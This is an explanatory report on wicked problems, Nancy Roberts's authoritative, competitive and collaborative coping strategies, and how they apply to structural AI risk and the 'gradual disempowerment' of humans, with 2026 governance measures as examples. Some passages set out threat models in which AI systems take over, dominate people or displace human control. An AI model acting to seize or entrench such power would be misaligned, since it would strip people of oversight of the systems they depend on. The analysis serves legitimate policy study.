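# Coping strategies for wicked problems and the division of structural AI risk into manageable parts

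## What is a wicked problem, and why might AI's effect on human influence be one?

A wicked problem is a social problem with no agreed definition or solution. The term entered general use through *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) by Rittel and Webber, a professor of design and a professor of city planning at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to explain why professions that had paved the streets and piped clean water into nearly every building kept failing to solve poverty and crime. The idea has since spread to environmental policy, health and business strategy.

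Some researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. This loss may also be a wicked problem. Governments and planners have two broad ways of dealing with wicked problems. They can settle who gets to define the problem, as in the three coping strategies described by Nancy Roberts, a scholar of public management. They can also tame the problem by narrowing its definition, goals, options or participants until they can handle it as an ordinary technical one.

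### Tame and wicked problems

A tame problem has a stable definition and a solution that people can check, though it may be very hard to solve. One of Rittel and Webber's examples is forcing checkmate in five moves in chess. The rules are clear, the player can try a line and take it back without penalty, and any competent player can check the answer.

Poverty is a wicked problem. It partly means low income, but low income may come from a weak regional economy, a lack of skills, or poor health. People who trace poverty to missing skills have more or less decided to reform the schools, and those who trace it to illness, to spend the money on clinics. Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can define such a problem before working on its solution, because choosing the definition is most of choosing the solution.

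Poverty differs from the chess puzzle in other ways too. The player stops at checkmate, while a government fighting poverty could always do a bit more, and in practice it stops when it runs out of money, time or patience. Nobody can mark its policy right or wrong either, because taxpayers, employers and poor families will call it better or worse according to their interests and values, and none of them has the authority to decide for the rest. Finally, each attempt has lasting effects. If the government tries a new curriculum, for example, a generation of pupils will carry the effects into adult life whether or not it worked.

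Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems and warned that treating a wicked problem as a tame one can be morally objectionable. Four of the properties are most relevant to AI: no agreed definition, no stopping point, answers that are only better or worse, and attempts that nobody can undo. Later scholars of public policy have complained that "wicked" became a catchword and that the contrast between wicked and tame problems is too stark. The complaint seems fair, since a city can measure the lead in its water even while its residents disagree about what poverty is.

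### Structural AI risk

People who worry about AI have often sorted its dangers into accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone, and misuse, such as a forger using AI to fake a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out harms that arise when the technology works as intended and nobody means to cause them. They pointed to the European railways before the First World War, which ran as designed and were not being misused. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables helped to widen the war by forcing governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all.

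Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include markets that drift towards monopoly because AI favours big companies, and employers who replace workers because machines have become better value. Their test is whether the danger would fall much if one person behaved differently, such as if an engineer were more careful or a criminal less malicious. With a structural risk it mostly would not, because the next person faces the same incentives. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

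The categories of accident, misuse and structural risk overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was therefore an accident with structural causes, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, uses it to argue that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. These three categories are therefore unlikely to divide the risk into manageable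 parts.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that many structural risks call for shared norms and institutions. They said these require a sufficiently common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor the lines, and political means to punish those who cross them. A wicked problem does not meet the first requirement, because people do not agree on how to define it.

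### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious case for structural AI risk in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. AI safety researchers have mostly discussed abrupt takeovers, in which a powerful system seizes control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence without a takeover if AI just keeps improving and spreading.

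The argument starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do today. This is partly because people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve human preferences because they need people in order to function. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages and fills its offices and army with citizens has to keep those citizens from becoming too sick or too angry to work, whatever its rulers privately want.

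As AI takes over the labour and much of the thinking, these systems depend less on people, and people lose some of the protection that this dependence gave them. Open control weakens too, since consumers without wages have little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may amplify faults that these systems already have. For example, a company that profits from keeping people at their screens longer than they would like already acts against their wishes, and a stronger optimiser would make it more effective at doing so.

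The loss looks different in each system:

- In the economy, people lose their jobs and also their part in economic decisions.
- In culture, AI-generated material changes which ideas spread. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader's rough notes on the paper, singles out this point for praise. Cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and thus alive, and that constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.
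- In the state, an administration run by AI may work efficiently without the participation through which citizens used to steer it.

The last step of the argument links the three systems. Economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. So when people lose influence over one system, it becomes harder to use the others to regain it. This is how Kulveit and colleagues get from several serious problems to an existential one, in which people lose influence over all the systems they depend on, effectively for good. The argument depends heavily on these links. If they were weak, voters who lost their wages could tax the owners of the machines, and the loss of influence would stop there.

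Giving every person a fully loyal AI adviser might not solve collective action problems, where everyone would gain from restraint but each party can gain by breaking it. A commenter speaking for the paper's side made this point in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, using the example of several small polities in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might start racing to be the first to commit to positions they could not back down from. The commenter considered it an open question whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

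### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the society in this story strangely passive in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). His objection is mostly sociological. On his reading, all the feedback between systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows a trend down. People notice what is happening to them, decide what it means, find allies and push back, sometimes violently.

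Jedlička gives many examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have bargained and gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that one account fits every country. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States regulates lightly, so he expects them to follow different paths. Fear of advanced AI might even change how it develops before it arrives, a possibility he calls the social singularity.

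The criticism identifies a real gap. According to Jedlička, the paper only touches on violent conflict and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution, which is a large assumption to make in passing.

However, Jedlička's history does not fully support his argument. The machine-breakers show that people resist, but he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The gradual story could still be true however much people protest, as long as the protests fail. They might also fail more often than before, because strikes work when employers need the strikers, and AI is supposed to remove that need.

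The best reply to the critique adds a second reason, from a paper that appeared some months earlier. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the capacity to resist could wear out before anyone tries to use it. Once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions skip it. Each time they do, the people who used to decide lose some practice and standing. Eventually they keep their votes and titles but lack the expertise to contest a decision. As for differences between countries, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mentions scenarios in which competent, well-meaning actors hand over control because they cannot otherwise stay competitive economically and militarily. A bloc that held back would face that pressure too.

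The matter remains unsettled, since the account of worn-out capacity concerns institutions around 2049 and nobody can test it yet. Much depends on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, that a suppressed revolt could entrench the existing order, and that past recoveries don't guarantee a recovery against AI that outthinks people. His critique makes a smooth and uniform decline in human influence look less likely, but it is a much weaker argument against an uneven decline.

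### Rival definitions and rival remedies

Nancy Roberts took disagreement over both the problem and the solution as the mark of a wicked problem. Gradual disempowerment has plenty of both.

A union negotiator sees the problem as lost jobs and would respond with protected roles or some redistribution of income. Others think the problem is who owns the machines. A sceptical commenter under *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online discussion of the paper, doubted that everybody would lose out, since shareholders or corrupt politicians would presumably get very rich and go on choosing what to consume. On that view, too few people keep their influence, and the remedy is to spread ownership or break up the largest firms. A third group cares most about democracy and would keep people involved in public decisions even where machines are faster and cheaper.

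Some people see no problem at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a danger, but it accepts the premise behind this view, that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. People can have meaningful agency without supervising every action. As long as they can still change course, handing over more work may just be progress.

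The remedies also conflict with each other. A generous state income would satisfy many people who worry about jobs, but someone who worries about democracy could see it as a step backwards, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Breaking up the big AI companies would spread power, but it might also intensify the competition that drives firms to replace people. Those who see no problem would see only drawbacks in these measures.

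Specialists also disagree about what losing control to AI means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) surveys their views and calls the discourse "diverse and divided". It cites Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and a 2024 work by Bales that separates three mechanisms. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised in this sense even if they were rich, healthy and took no orders from AI.

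A numerical measure of human influence would help if people could agree on what it should count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale from 0, meaning no meaningful human agency, to 1, meaning strong and effective influence. It acknowledges that any score involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and that the scale does not show how influence is distributed among people. A country ruled by a few hundred owners might therefore get the same score as a country of active voters.

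So the case for calling the problem wicked is strong on how to define it. The case is nearly as strong on when to stop, since no amount of human influence is obviously enough, and on how to judge answers, since people differ in how much influence they would trade for cheaper and better services. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm would be effectively irreversible, which is part of what their critics dispute. Rittel and Webber meant something narrower by irreversibility, that attempts at a solution leave traces, and this holds even if the critics are right. They had already noticed it with computers. An office that computerises its paperwork saves money, but its structure becomes harder to change, and the people who control the information may use their new power to block later reforms. Jedlička expects something similar on a larger scale, with workers and firms whose livelihoods depend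 on AI forming a bloc to defend it. If a government hands a department to AI as an experiment, the staff who knew how to do the work may have left by the time it wants to end the experiment.

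## What are Roberts's three coping strategies, and how does one choose among them?

In *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution*, Roberts (2000) described three strategies for wicked problems, where people agree on neither the problem nor the remedy. She suggested choosing among them by looking at who has power over the decision. In the authoritative strategy, a few people decide for everyone. In the competitive strategy, rivals fight over the decision, and in the collaborative strategy, the affected parties work it out together. Roberts called these coping strategies because she expected wicked problems to last for some time.

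### Three types of problem

Roberts sorts problems by how much people disagree about them. In a simple problem, people agree on what is wrong and how to fix it, as when machinists know how to repair a broken machine. In a complex problem, they agree on what is wrong but not on how to fix it. Her example is a community whose test scores show that its pupils are not learning. Some residents want to spend more on the schools, some want better teachers, and others want vouchers so that parents can choose between public and private schools.

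With a wicked problem, people also disagree about what is wrong. Roberts describes a rural community that is short of water while wealthy outsiders buy second homes, developers propose more golf courses, and locals drive ever further to find jobs and houses they can afford. The problem might be housing, jobs, transport, or too much growth. Officials start saving water one year and give up when the weather changes. Housing dominates one election and jobs the next, and opponents of a plan can go to court or vote out the people behind it.

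Roberts sorts problems only by how much people disagree about them, whereas Rittel and Webber used ten properties to describe wicked problems. An outsider can judge the level of disagreement by listening to the arguments. The drawback is that a problem can change type just because people's opinions change.

### The decision rule

Her rule asks three questions in order:

1. How much do people disagree? If they disagree about both the problem and the solution, the problem is wicked and the next question applies.
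2. Is power dispersed among many parties? If a few parties hold it, they can use an authoritative strategy.
3. If power is dispersed, are the parties struggling over it? If they are, the competitive strategy fits. If they are not, they can collaborate.

If one board in the rural community controlled the water and all the building permits, it could decide what the problem was and act. If the developers, the farmers and the town could each block the others and were already in court, they would be competing even if none of them had chosen to. They could collaborate if each had some power and none was trying to take power from the others.

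The answers show which strategy the distribution of power allows, but that strategy may not work best. For example, a board with complete control could follow the rule correctly and still run the wells dry.

### Authority

An authoritative strategy reduces the number of people who have a say. Their authority may come from expertise, rank, information or force, but everyone else has to accept what they decide. When the US Congress could not agree on which military bases to close, it formed a committee with broad authority to recommend closures.

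Small groups decide faster and quarrel less. Specialists also have knowledge and tools that others lack, and they save time by not explaining every technical point.

The obvious danger is that the authorities get it wrong. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency modeled the deaths that arsenic from the ASARCO plant in Tacoma, Washington, was likely to cause. Residents pointed out that the model relied on mistaken assumptions about the terrain. It also left out the jobs that would be lost if the plant closed. Better maps would have fixed the first fault. The second arose because the question went to an environmental agency, whose analysts had not been asked to weigh the arsenic against the jobs, as the residents had to.

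Roberts adds that citizens who leave problem-solving to experts grow distant from the important issues of their time. A similar worry about AI is that people who stop making decisions eventually lose the ability to contest them.

### Competition

In a competitive strategy, each party assumes that it loses if its opponents win the right to define the problem, so the parties put much of their effort into gaining power.

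Competition has advantages. Rivals look for new ideas, and if they keep displacing one another, none of them can become entrenched. Deadlock may even be desirable when people disagree about where to go, an assumption that Roberts finds in the US Constitution. As an example of a new idea, she thought that hydrogen fuel cells might resolve the environmental damage from oil and petrol, but a quarter of a century later they have not.

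For example, the parties at the Port of Oakland in California fought for years over plans to dredge the harbour for new container ships, which needed 30 to 40 feet of water. The lawsuits and official reviews cost an enormous amount. Meanwhile, the Port of Los Angeles set up a forum of several agencies and cities to plan its own expansion, and it took the business that Oakland could not handle. Roberts comes closest here to comparing two strategies on similar problems, but the ports may have differed in ways she does not examine.

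A party that keeps winning can gain enough power to move from a competitive strategy to an authoritative one. The American admiral Hyman Rickover built up his expertise in nuclear technology over many years and outlasted his rivals among the technical experts. He eventually controlled both the military and civilian branches of the field, and few people dared to question him. His wins had concentrated power, which changed the answer to the second question in Roberts's rule.

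### Collaboration

Parties collaborate when they expect to achieve more together than separately. In a research consortium, for example, companies share the cost and risk of developing a technology that would be very expensive for any one of them.

Every extra participant in a collaboration means more meetings and more people to persuade. The parties have to settle whose procedures to follow, and people from strongly hierarchical organisations often have little practice at working this way. Collaboration can also fail badly if discussion turns into a long quarrel that hardens the parties' positions.

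The consortium is a weak example for Roberts. Its members have presumably agreed on what they want to develop, so by her definition their problem is not wicked. The same is true of most of her other short examples, such as military alliances and firms that outsource work to suppliers. Her case for using collaboration on wicked problems depends mostly on one long example from Afghanistan.

### The Afghanistan workshop

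In 1997, when Afghanistan had been at war for about two decades, the United Nations decided to look for better ways to help countries in crisis. UN agencies, foreign donors and charities were working independently in Afghanistan, often duplicating one another's work. They also disagreed about their goals. Some wanted to make aid conditional on the Taliban changing its treatment of women, while others thought women's lives would get worse without the aid.

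The UN planned to bring these organisations together to agree on a common strategy. A workshop would gather their views, and a mission team of experts would turn them into a framework for everyone to follow. The preparations went badly. The organisers had wanted a country where the fighting had stopped, but they went ahead in Afghanistan and had to move the workshop to Islamabad, in Pakistan, for safety. Participants heard about it only the week before. The organisers expected 30 to 40 people, but over 80 came.

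The participants identified 247 issues, grouped them into 25 categories and chose 14 to work on. Small groups then wrote strategies and action plans for each. The participants decided everything by consensus, apart from one exercise in ranking priorities. The dispute over the treatment of women threatened to split the meeting, so those who wanted to discuss it did so at lunch or in the evenings.

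Then the mission team took over, and the work stalled. Its members included economists, historians, political scientists and managers, and they could not agree on what a framework was. They split the topics among themselves and sent drafts round for months. When Roberts last heard, policy makers had still not met to approve the result.

The people working in the field carried on without it. They kept meeting over the following year and set up a board of charities, UN staff and donors to oversee programmes in five regions. They agreed to fund only work that supported their common priorities and, in principle, to monitor that work jointly.

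Roberts attributes the difference to how each group treated disagreement. The workshop participants had spent their time learning one another's views. Most of the experts had only watched, and some had not attended, yet they expected to reconcile conflicts that had developed over years. They were using an authoritative strategy, which Roberts says can tame a wicked problem only where power is "concentrated and uncontested". Here many organisations held power, and none had agreed to let the mission team decide.

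Roberts drew four lessons. Organisers should gather everyone with a stake in the problem to learn from one another, and they should let the meeting take shape as it goes instead of planning every step. They should also beware of taming a wicked problem by handing it to experts or leaders when nobody is really in control. Finally, people have to "fail into collaboration", accepting its extra burdens only after they have seen authority and competition fail, as many of the aid workers had.

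The claim that people must fail before they collaborate is less certain. Companies can join a research consortium simply to share costs, without having failed first. And if failure is necessary, collaboration will come late to problems where every attempt has lasting effects.

Roberts designed and facilitated the workshop, so she had a stake in its success. She reports boards, meetings and agreements as achievements, but does not say whether Afghans were healthier or safer as a result. Her list of those present includes Afghan charities but none of the warring parties, although she recommends getting the whole system into the room. The workshop was collaborative, but it made progress partly by taming the problem. It narrowed 247 issues to 14 and moved the most divisive one to the evenings.

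### The 2018 revision

In *Wicked Problem Territory and the Design Strategy*, Roberts (2018) separates some of the things she had earlier grouped together. She maps problems on two axes, conflict over the problem and conflict over the solution. Problems with low conflict on both are simple, those with high conflict on both are wicked, and those with high conflict on only one are complex. For example, American engineers faced a complex problem when they agreed on the goal of getting astronauts to the Moon and back but argued over which of four ways to do it.

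In the last corner, which is new, people agree on a solution but not on the problem it is meant to solve. For instance, members of the US Congress may disagree about what the country's problems are, while most agree on spending money in their home districts.

A problem's place on the map can change as people learn. Tobacco was once not seen as a problem. Then people fought over the research and whether tobacco was harmful. Once the evidence had built up, they argued mainly about whether to tax, restrict or ban it.

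Roberts also came to doubt that something like poverty should be called a wicked problem, because naming the problem this way implies a definition that people have not agreed on. She prefers to speak of a territory in which people are arguing. The name "gradual disempowerment" raises the same difficulty, since someone who sees the same events as progress would reject it.

The 2018 paper lists six strategies:

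| Strategy | What ends the argument | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | One side wins | The winner can act | The losers may wait for another chance to fight |
| Authority | Leaders decide | Someone takes responsibility | Leaders may misjudge the problem and the remedy |
| Rational-analytic | Experts work through fixed steps, from stating the problem to checking the result | The path is clear | Nobody can start until people agree on the problem |
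| Taming | Someone narrows the problem or the options | The task gets easier | People lose sight of the whole |
| Collaborative | The parties find terms that all can accept | Those who took part support the result | It is slow, and hard to do with large numbers |
| Design | A team builds trial versions and tests them with those affected | People learn and find new ideas | A local success may not work elsewhere |

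In 2000 Roberts treated expertise as one source of authority, but experts now have their own strategy, the rational-analytic one. The analysts who modelled the arsenic in Tacoma would fit better there.

The more important change is that Roberts came to distinguish taming from the authoritative strategy. In 2000 Roberts equated the two, because handing a problem to a few people reduces the conflict. By 2018 authority was about who decides, and taming was about how much of the problem they take on. Leaders can use their authority on an enormous problem without narrowing it first. Officials can also tame a problem without settling who is in charge, for example by putting up signs beside a polluted lake that warn people not to eat the fish. The two still overlap, since one of Roberts's five ways of taming is to shut out people who would disagree.

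Dividing gradual disempowerment into parts is a form of taming in this later sense. A government could decree how to divide it, rivals could fight over the division, or the affected parties could decide on it together.

### Can people agree on who holds power?

The 2018 paper does not repeat the questions about power, so the rule from 2000 remains Roberts's clearest guide to choosing a strategy. But the rule works only if someone can tell who holds the power, and who holds it may depend on what the problem is. If the rural community's problem is water, whoever controls the wells has power. If it is housing, landowners and planners matter more, and if it is jobs, employers do. People who disagree about the problem will probably also disagree about whose power matters.

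The same thing happened in Afghanistan, where the mission team behaved as if it had the authority to write the strategy, although the organisations in the field had never given it that authority. Roberts could see this clearly afterwards, but a manager needs to know it beforehand.

A rough answer may still be good enough. No organisation in Afghanistan could have forced the others to accept a decision. This was clear before the workshop, because the UN coordinator had been trying to work by consensus without success. Anyone applying the rule would have been right to avoid leaving the strategy to a panel of experts. The rule seems more useful for ruling out a strategy than for picking the right one.

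The rule also leaves out cases where a few people hold power but many others dispute their right to it, because a struggle over power matters under the rule only when that power is dispersed. Roberts's own examples of authority include the US Supreme Court's role in disputes over reproductive rights. The Court had the power to decide, but opponents of its 1973 ruling on abortion fought it for nearly fifty years, until the Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

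Other scholars would question whether concentrated power is an opportunity. In *Wicked and less wicked problems*, Alford and Head (2017) set out to show that problems vary in how wicked they are. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government's summary of their paper (ANZSOG, 2021) lists six conditions that make a problem more likely to be wicked, including that very powerful parties can overwhelm weaker ones. Under Roberts's rule, the same situation is a reason to let the powerful decide. The two views are compatible if the rule only describes what is possible, but a weaker party would have good reason to object if someone used it as advice.

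### How many types are enough?

Alford and Head mainly object to dividing problems simply into wicked and tame. As ANZSOG summarises it, this division makes hard problems look indivisible, with no place to start, and encourages people to demand sweeping solutions and count anything less as defeat. Alford and Head replace it with a grid of nine boxes. One axis is how well decision-makers understand the problem and its solution, and the other is whether the people involved share knowledge and interests. They then suggest which kinds of collaboration suit which kinds of problem, and they would judge the results by progress rather than by whether the problem is solved.

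Roberts thinks the second side of their grid mixes three separate matters: how willing people are to cooperate, who knows what, and whose values clash. She also argues against building a strategy into the definition of a problem, because people should be free to choose a strategy once they know what problem they face. Her objection is fair, but the grid also makes a fair point. Two groups may quarrel because each knows something the other does not, or because they want different things. Sharing information could settle the first kind of quarrel but might make the second worse, and Roberts's map would put both in the same place.

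The political scientist Guy Peters, cited in Head's *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (2022), makes the more basic objection that uncritical use of "wicked" has undermined its value for analysis. Roberts agrees that people have overused the word, and she proposes measuring how much conflict there is over problems and solutions. That would at least provide a test of when the word applies, though she does not carry out the measurement.

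Turnbull and Hoppe would drop the term "wicked problem" altogether. In *Problematizing wickedness* (2018), they argue that problems become this difficult only when people keep so much political distance from one another that they cannot reach even partial answers. Practitioners get around this by breaking the problem into smaller ones and negotiating over each. This criticism applies less to Roberts's approach than to most, because she already defines wickedness by how people disagree. But it does suggest that her rule treats conflict too much as fixed. In Islamabad, the participants arrived reluctant and divided, and the workshop made them more willing to cooperate.

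Roberts herself points out another weakness of measuring conflict, which is that people can agree and be wrong, as when nearly everyone believed the Sun went round the Earth. A danger that few people have noticed would cause little conflict, so her map would put it in the simple corner or leave it off. This matters for a gradual loss of influence, because the power to decide may already have moved by the time people are arguing about it.

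### Mixing the strategies

Roberts's rule leads to one strategy at a time, but governments rarely work like that. Head finds her three strategies useful but too coarse to cover what political leaders do. He offers seven, which he says usually occur in combination:

- avoiding or denying the problem
- imposing a solution by force of office
- managing small pieces of it separately
- leaving it to technical experts
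- making gradual adjustments
- collaborating with the affected parties
- coping with the effects and trying to prevent worse

Roberts assumes that somebody wants to deal with the problem, so the scheme does not include avoidance. In practice, leaders often deny that the problem exists or say that dealing with it is someone else's job.

Roberts's cases also mix strategies. Los Angeles collaborated at home while competing with Oakland for ships, and Rickover first competed and then took charge. Congress argued over the military bases and then handed the decision to a committee. The mixture failed in Afghanistan. The mission team there, like the committee on bases, was a small group that took over a question from a larger one, but Congress had chosen to hand its question over and the aid organisations had not.

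## How have the three strategies worked, and what happens when they are applied to AI?

### Authority and the military bases

Congress created the military base commissions, one of Roberts's examples of authority, because it could not close bases by itself. Members had reason to defend bases in their own states or districts. Laws from the 1970s also made the Pentagon notify Congress of proposed closures and report on their economic, environmental and strategic effects. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, these requirements effectively prevented closures between 1977 and 1988.

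The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* describes how Congress broke the deadlock. A 1988 law set up a bipartisan commission to list bases to close. Congress had to accept or reject the whole list, so members could not save individual bases. The defense secretary appointed the first commission, which drew complaints of partisanship. The president appointed the later commissions with the Senate's consent.

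The four commissions between 1988 and 1995 recommended 97 major closures and hundreds of smaller changes. GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2002) reports the Pentagon's estimate that it had cut its domestic infrastructure by about 20 percent and saved $16.7 billion by 2001. A later GAO report, also called *Military Base Closures*, put the savings at $28.9 billion by 2003. The figures are rough because the armed services rarely updated them and left out some costs, such as federal help for the affected towns. Those towns mostly recovered. In 2001, 44 of 62 communities near major closures had unemployment below the national rate.

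The next round, in 2005, went less well. It closed another 24 major bases, but GAO found that the cost had grown from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of construction. Expected savings fell from $4.2 billion a year to $3.8 billion. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) traced part of the trouble to the Pentagon, which had often given the commission figures that underestimated what a recommendation would require. Government Executive (2013) reported that the auditors also criticized the Pentagon for setting no target for reducing excess infrastructure, though it had set one in 1995. The commissioners had plenty of authority but depended on the Pentagon's figures, much as the residents of Tacoma depended on the analysts' model of their terrain.

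The base-closure commissions are good evidence that authority can break a deadlock, but weaker evidence about wicked problems. By 1988 most of Congress accepted that the country had more bases than it needed but disagreed about which ones to close. Under Roberts's definition, that makes base closure a complex problem, not a wicked one.

### Collaboration and the environment

Researchers have studied collaboration more than the other two strategies, though usually not in a way that allows a comparison. Ansell and Gash, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2007), reviewed 137 cases in which public agencies and outside groups tried to reach decisions together. Their definition required the outside groups to take part in the decision itself, so an agency that only asked people for their views did not count.

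Ansell and Gash had hoped to test the cases statistically, but the original researchers had used different terms and recorded different things. Instead, Ansell and Gash built a model of collaboration from one batch of studies and revised it against three more. Most of the cases covered a single project each, and American projects and natural resources were overrepresented.

The review could not determine whether collaboration works better than "adversarial or managerial governance", which correspond roughly to Roberts's competition and authority. Very few of the studies examined results. Most assessed whether participants bargained in good faith, reached a consensus and felt satisfied. Roberts's account of the Afghanistan workshop also leaves out results.

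Ansell and Gash could say more about when people collaborate at all:

- **They need each other.** Bitter enemies may bargain seriously if neither can win alone, while groups that trust each other may not bother if each can get what it wants by itself.
- **They have nowhere else to go.** In Nevada, opponents of protection for a tortoise went to court to overturn its emergency listing as an endangered species. The court refused, and successful talks followed.
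- **Power is not too lopsided.** In Ontario, companies had informal access to senior officials, which undermined an attempt to make policy on job training and workplace safety collaboratively.
- **They have time.** Former opponents build trust slowly, and they usually need some early, concrete successes to keep going.

Most of the experiments began after adversarial or managerial methods had failed. This fits Roberts's claim that people have to fail with other methods before they collaborate, although it does not prove that failure is necessary.

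In a second line of research, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) did try to measure results. For *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, they coded 307 published case studies of environmental decisions in 23 Western democracies. They recorded who took part, how the participants communicated and how much influence the authority delegated to them. They then looked at how strongly the resulting decision protected the environment.

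Participation and environmental protection were correlated, but most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for what the public authority wanted. Authorities that care about the environment also tend to involve more people, so their goals may explain much of the result. Deliberation and delegating influence still made a significant difference, while simpler forms of communication did not. Intensive communication also helped where earlier attempts at a decision had failed, which again fits Roberts's claim.

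The results in the group's 2023 version, which covers 305 cases from 22 countries, are more favorable to participation. Communication, delegated power and the mix of participants all had robust effects, even after the researchers controlled for the authority's goals. Intensive communication predicted stronger conservation, but not stronger protection of people's health. *Pathways to Implementation*, which draws on 307 coded cases of the same kind, also found that participation had a generally positive effect, especially where people communicated intensively and had power to decide. The finding about delegated power is the most trustworthy because it holds in every version.

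These studies measured the wording of plans, agreements and permits, so a strict plan counted as a success even if the river stayed dirty. They also took a higher environmental standard as the goal. That is sensible for environmental research, but people in a town that had lost its paper mill might call the same decision a failure, because people facing a wicked problem also disagree about what counts as success.

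### Little to go on for competition

There is little comparable evidence on competition. Ansell and Gash found that researchers rarely compared collaboration systematically with adversarial methods, and Roberts offers little evidence beyond the example of the ports of Oakland and Los Angeles.

The available evidence may also be biased against competition. People who study collaboration mostly study places where another approach had already failed. If two factions settled their dispute at an election, they had no reason to set up a forum, and researchers of forums would not have written about them. The literature therefore contains many failures of competition and few of its successes, so the number of stories about lawsuits does not show that competition is the worst strategy.

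### What governments and developers are doing about AI

In 2026, governments and AI developers used all three strategies. The table sorts the main measures by the strategy that each most resembles.

| Measure | Closest strategy | Problem it addresses | Does that include gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, from 2 August | Authority | Serious risks from the most capable models | Arguably in law, hardly in practice |
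| US Super Intelligence Force, October | Authority | American leadership in AI, plus risks it has yet to set out | Not so far |
| US Justice Department task force, November | Authority | Misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters | No |
| Rivalry between developers | Competition | Falling behind | No, and it may make it worse |
| Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause, February | Competition | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and the cost of pausing alone | No |
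| White House Accord, September | Collaboration among a few parties | How AI companies police themselves | No |
| Developers' calls to pace AI progress, September | Collaboration | AI advancing faster than safeguards | Indirectly |
| US-China dialogue, September | Collaboration | AI incidents and rivalry between the two countries | No sign of it yet |

The European Commission has the clearest authority. It can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, require them to reduce a risk, and fine them. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to society as a whole, and this definition could cover a gradual loss of human influence. But the code that developers follow concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

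The American measures are harder to classify. Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. It will also review how people report AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents.

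A small group that answers to the president resembles the authority strategy, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out that Trump has not said what powers the group will have. The base commissions, by contrast, could send Congress a list that it had to accept or reject as a whole. Clayton expects oversight of AI to develop through discussion, as he says it did in finance, where the industry created risk models in cooperation with its regulators.

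According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will also talk to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. By Ansell and Gash's definition, this is consultation rather than collaboration unless those groups take part in the decision. The difference may matter, because delegated power was the feature most reliably associated with stronger results in the environmental studies.

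Trump has already used his authority to decide what to call the subject. Five days before he announced the Force, he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. As Roberts would expect, the name also defines the subject. It draws attention to extremely capable machines and whoever builds them first, but doesn't obviously cover a clerk who loses her say in a welfare office because of fairly ordinary software.

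The Justice Department has defined its part of the problem more narrowly. On 5 November it announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, quotes the founding memorandum on misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and people engaged in fraud. Prosecutors can charge a culprit in each of these cases, but they cannot when a thousand firms each replace a few managers with software, because no one has committed a crime.

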